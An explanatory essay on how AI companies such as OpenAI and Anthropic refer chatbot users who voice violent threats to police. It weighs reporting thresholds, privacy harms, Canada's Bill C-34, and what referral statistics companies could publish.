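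OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals between July and September 2026, or slightly more than two a day. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) noted that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say which countries were involved or how many referrals led to an arrest. OpenAI said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots".

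It supported that statement with links to two news stories. One is about a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on August 13 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He was therefore arrested around June 20, so OpenAI must have made the referral before the quarter it was reporting on. The other story is about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

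The farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators lacked important context, because the meaning of a message can depend on whether the user introduced the violence, was answering a question or was continuing a story that the chatbot had helped to write. A provider that refers someone to the police should normally include both sides of the relevant conversations.

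Referrals now seem to be a major way chats reach the police. In the first half of 2026, governments made 146 formal requests to OpenAI for user content, plus 28 emergency requests. OpenAI volunteered more cases than that in the following three months. The comparison is rough because one request can cover several accounts and OpenAI does not say how much text it includes in a referral.

Anthropic also refers users to law enforcement. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases, based on local and technology news reports. One Friday in August, a user in San Francisco claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as the target. Anthropic told the police on Tuesday morning, more than three days later. The man said he had been joking, and by early September he had not been arrested or charged. About six weeks after the first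 case, a woman in Florida told Claude she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and later that she had a new gun. Deputies arrested her, and she was charged with a felony. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

Brinsa objects that Anthropic has published no threshold for either decision, though he does not argue that it should have stayed silent. The first case also shows that a referral can be slow even when the threat is against the company's own staff. A threshold based on imminence makes little sense unless someone can act on it at weekends.

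### The case for reporting sooner

The main argument for a lower threshold is that the police can check things a provider can't. OpenAI's reviewers know what a user typed, while the police may be able to find out whether that person owns a gun, has threatened a classmate or is already known to a mental health team. Those facts could make an ambiguous conversation alarming or obviously harmless, but nobody will combine them with the chats if the provider waits until the chats alone prove the danger.

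Some people also don't trust the companies to set the threshold themselves. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, said cases like Tumbler Ridge expose the risks of self-regulation, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). He contrasted self-regulation with a rule that requires companies to report violent threats. Such a rule would at least make companies more consistent and make it harder for an executive to overrule a reviewer.

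The downside of a lower threshold depends on who the extra referrals are about. Suppose a company makes 800 referrals a year, roughly OpenAI's recent pace, and six of them concern people who would otherwise kill someone. Suppose also that a lower threshold would raise the total to 5,000 referrals, nine of them about such people.

| | Referrals | Future killers among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
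| Higher threshold | 800 | 6 | 0.75% |
| Lower threshold | 5,000 | 9 | 0.18% |
| Added by the change | 4,200 | 3 | 0.07% |

These numbers are invented because no real ones are available. The company would report another 1,400 people for each additional killer. Many people would accept that if each report led to a short, polite conversation with a trained officer that had a good chance of preventing the killing, but few would if each report led to 54 days in custody. The right threshold therefore depends partly on how the local police respond, which an AI company on another continent may know little about.

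### Objections to police reporting

Innocent people suffer most of this harm. A novelist may describe a massacre, and a furious employee may fantasise about attacking a manager without meaning it. A police visit can't be undone on appeal the way a wrongful ban can, and it could frighten their children or make them lose their job. It could also be dangerous if officers arrive expecting an armed attacker.

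Reporting may also discourage people from seeking help. A man frightened by his own violent thoughts might tell a chatbot before he tells any person. If he expects the police to come, he may tell nobody, and then the chatbot can't persuade him to call a crisis line. Altman himself had called for chats to have the kind of privacy people expect from a therapist, lawyer or doctor, as Futurism noted when OpenAI's reporting policy drew criticism in 2025.

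A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* made the same objection about therapy, warning that patients would stop confiding in therapists and that violence might increase as a result. Providers could study the size of this effect on chatbot users without identifying anyone. They could use private analytics, such as Google's Urania, to check whether conversations about violent thoughts become less common after the press reports an arrest. A fall would be a warning sign, though some users might have moved to another company's model.

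OpenAI already accepts the argument for users at risk of suicide. In 2025 it said it would not automatically refer them to the police, out of respect for their privacy, according to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. Treating threats to others differently is reasonable, because the potential victims have not agreed to the risk. But the same user can pose both risks. The Tumbler Ridge attacker also died by suicide, and a reviewer who files such a case under self-harm could overlook the danger to other people.

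Civil-liberties groups worry more about the relationship between companies and the state. Canada's Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms posted on its website an Epoch Times article arguing that the bill's unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue will make companies overcautious. This concern is somewhat overstated for police reports, since the bill does not penalise a company for failing to make one, but it is stronger for monitoring. One section of the bill is headed "Proactive search of content not required", yet a chatbot can only interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill if software is checking what users write.

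The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people against unreasonable searches by the state. When a company volunteers a conversation, the police can learn about it without having to justify a search. A legal duty to disclose conversations might also make the company search on the state's behalf, and a Canadian court could well treat that as a search by the state.

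The rules would also matter outside Canada. If Canada can require reports of users who may commit violence, another government can demand reports of users it calls extremists. A provider with users in many countries needs a policy on which police forces it will inform, and the Brazilian case shows that one government can pass information to another. In *OpenMedia to CHPC*, Schuler describes how the digital-rights group OpenMedia asked Canadian MPs in November to include protections for users' rights in the safety plans that companies must file. These plans could specify what a company sends to the police and what it withholds.

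### Steps short of the police

A company can also alert someone closer to the user. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that it would notify parents with linked accounts when their teenager breaks its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). In April it had said it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact, whom it could notify if the user seemed to need support.

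These measures are less intrusive than a police visit and may help a troubled user more. But they work only if someone has already linked an account or named a contact, which a person planning a murder is unlikely to do. Relatives may also be in danger. Two of the people killed in Tumbler Ridge were the attacker's relatives, and the Brazilian farmer's alleged target was his son. Reviewers therefore need to consider who might be at risk before deciding whom to tell.

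The strongest case is for a fairly modest change that would let trained reviewers consult a specialist police unit when they believe a user may really intend to kill, even if the attack does not seem close. The unit could check its own records first and visit the user only if those records or the chats gave it a good reason. This would have suited the reported facts of the June 2025 decision better than waiting until an attack seemed imminent or having to report every violent remark. It still requires the police to act carefully, which can be checked only with data on past referrals.

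### Why nobody can calculate the precision

Outsiders can't calculate the precision of OpenAI's 200 or so referrals, meaning the share that were justified, because the company has not published what happened to the people it reported. The published total would be the same whether the precision was 2% or 80%.

Even with complete police records, it would be hard to tell whether a referral was justified. An arrest doesn't prove that someone would have attacked, and a report that led to no arrest may still have been warranted. If OpenAI had called the RCMP in June 2025, an officer had visited, and the user had received help and never hurt anyone, the records would show only a report about a young person who committed no violence. The referral would look like a false positive even if it had prevented the shooting.

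A useful report would therefore give several outcomes separately instead of one success rate. It would also cover the cases the company decided not to refer, since another case like Tumbler Ridge would be among them.

| Figure to publish | What it would help readers judge | Listed in Bill C-34? |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals, by police agency | Growth, and which states receive users' data | Yes |
| Accounts flagged, reviewed, escalated and referred | How selective each stage is | No |
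| Time from flag to referral | Whether urgent cases wait over a weekend | No |
| Results after a year: no action, offer of help, arrest, charge, conviction | Precision, under several definitions | No |
| People detained and later cleared | Harm to innocent users | No |
| Serious attacks by users the company had flagged but not referred | Whether the threshold is too high | No |
| Users banned for violence who were later found on new accounts | Whether bans hold | No |

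The bill lets the government add items by regulation, so Parliament would not need to amend it to require these. The main practical difficulties are that police forces may not tell a company what they found, and that readers could identify people from small numbers in small countries.

An independent auditor could avoid much of this difficulty by following up a random sample. Suppose the auditor examined 50 of 200 referrals and found that 10 involved a serious danger. The estimated precision would be 20%, and the true figure would probably lie between about 10% and 33%. That range is wide, but it is far better than no estimate. The auditor would not have to publish any individual case.

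OpenAI already publishes something similar for government requests. In the second half of 2025, it received 75 requests for content and disclosed data in response to 62 of them. These figures don't show whether the disclosures were justified. The company has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, with the first covering July to December 2026. According to Rijo, it has not committed to including referrals by country or any other specific measure.
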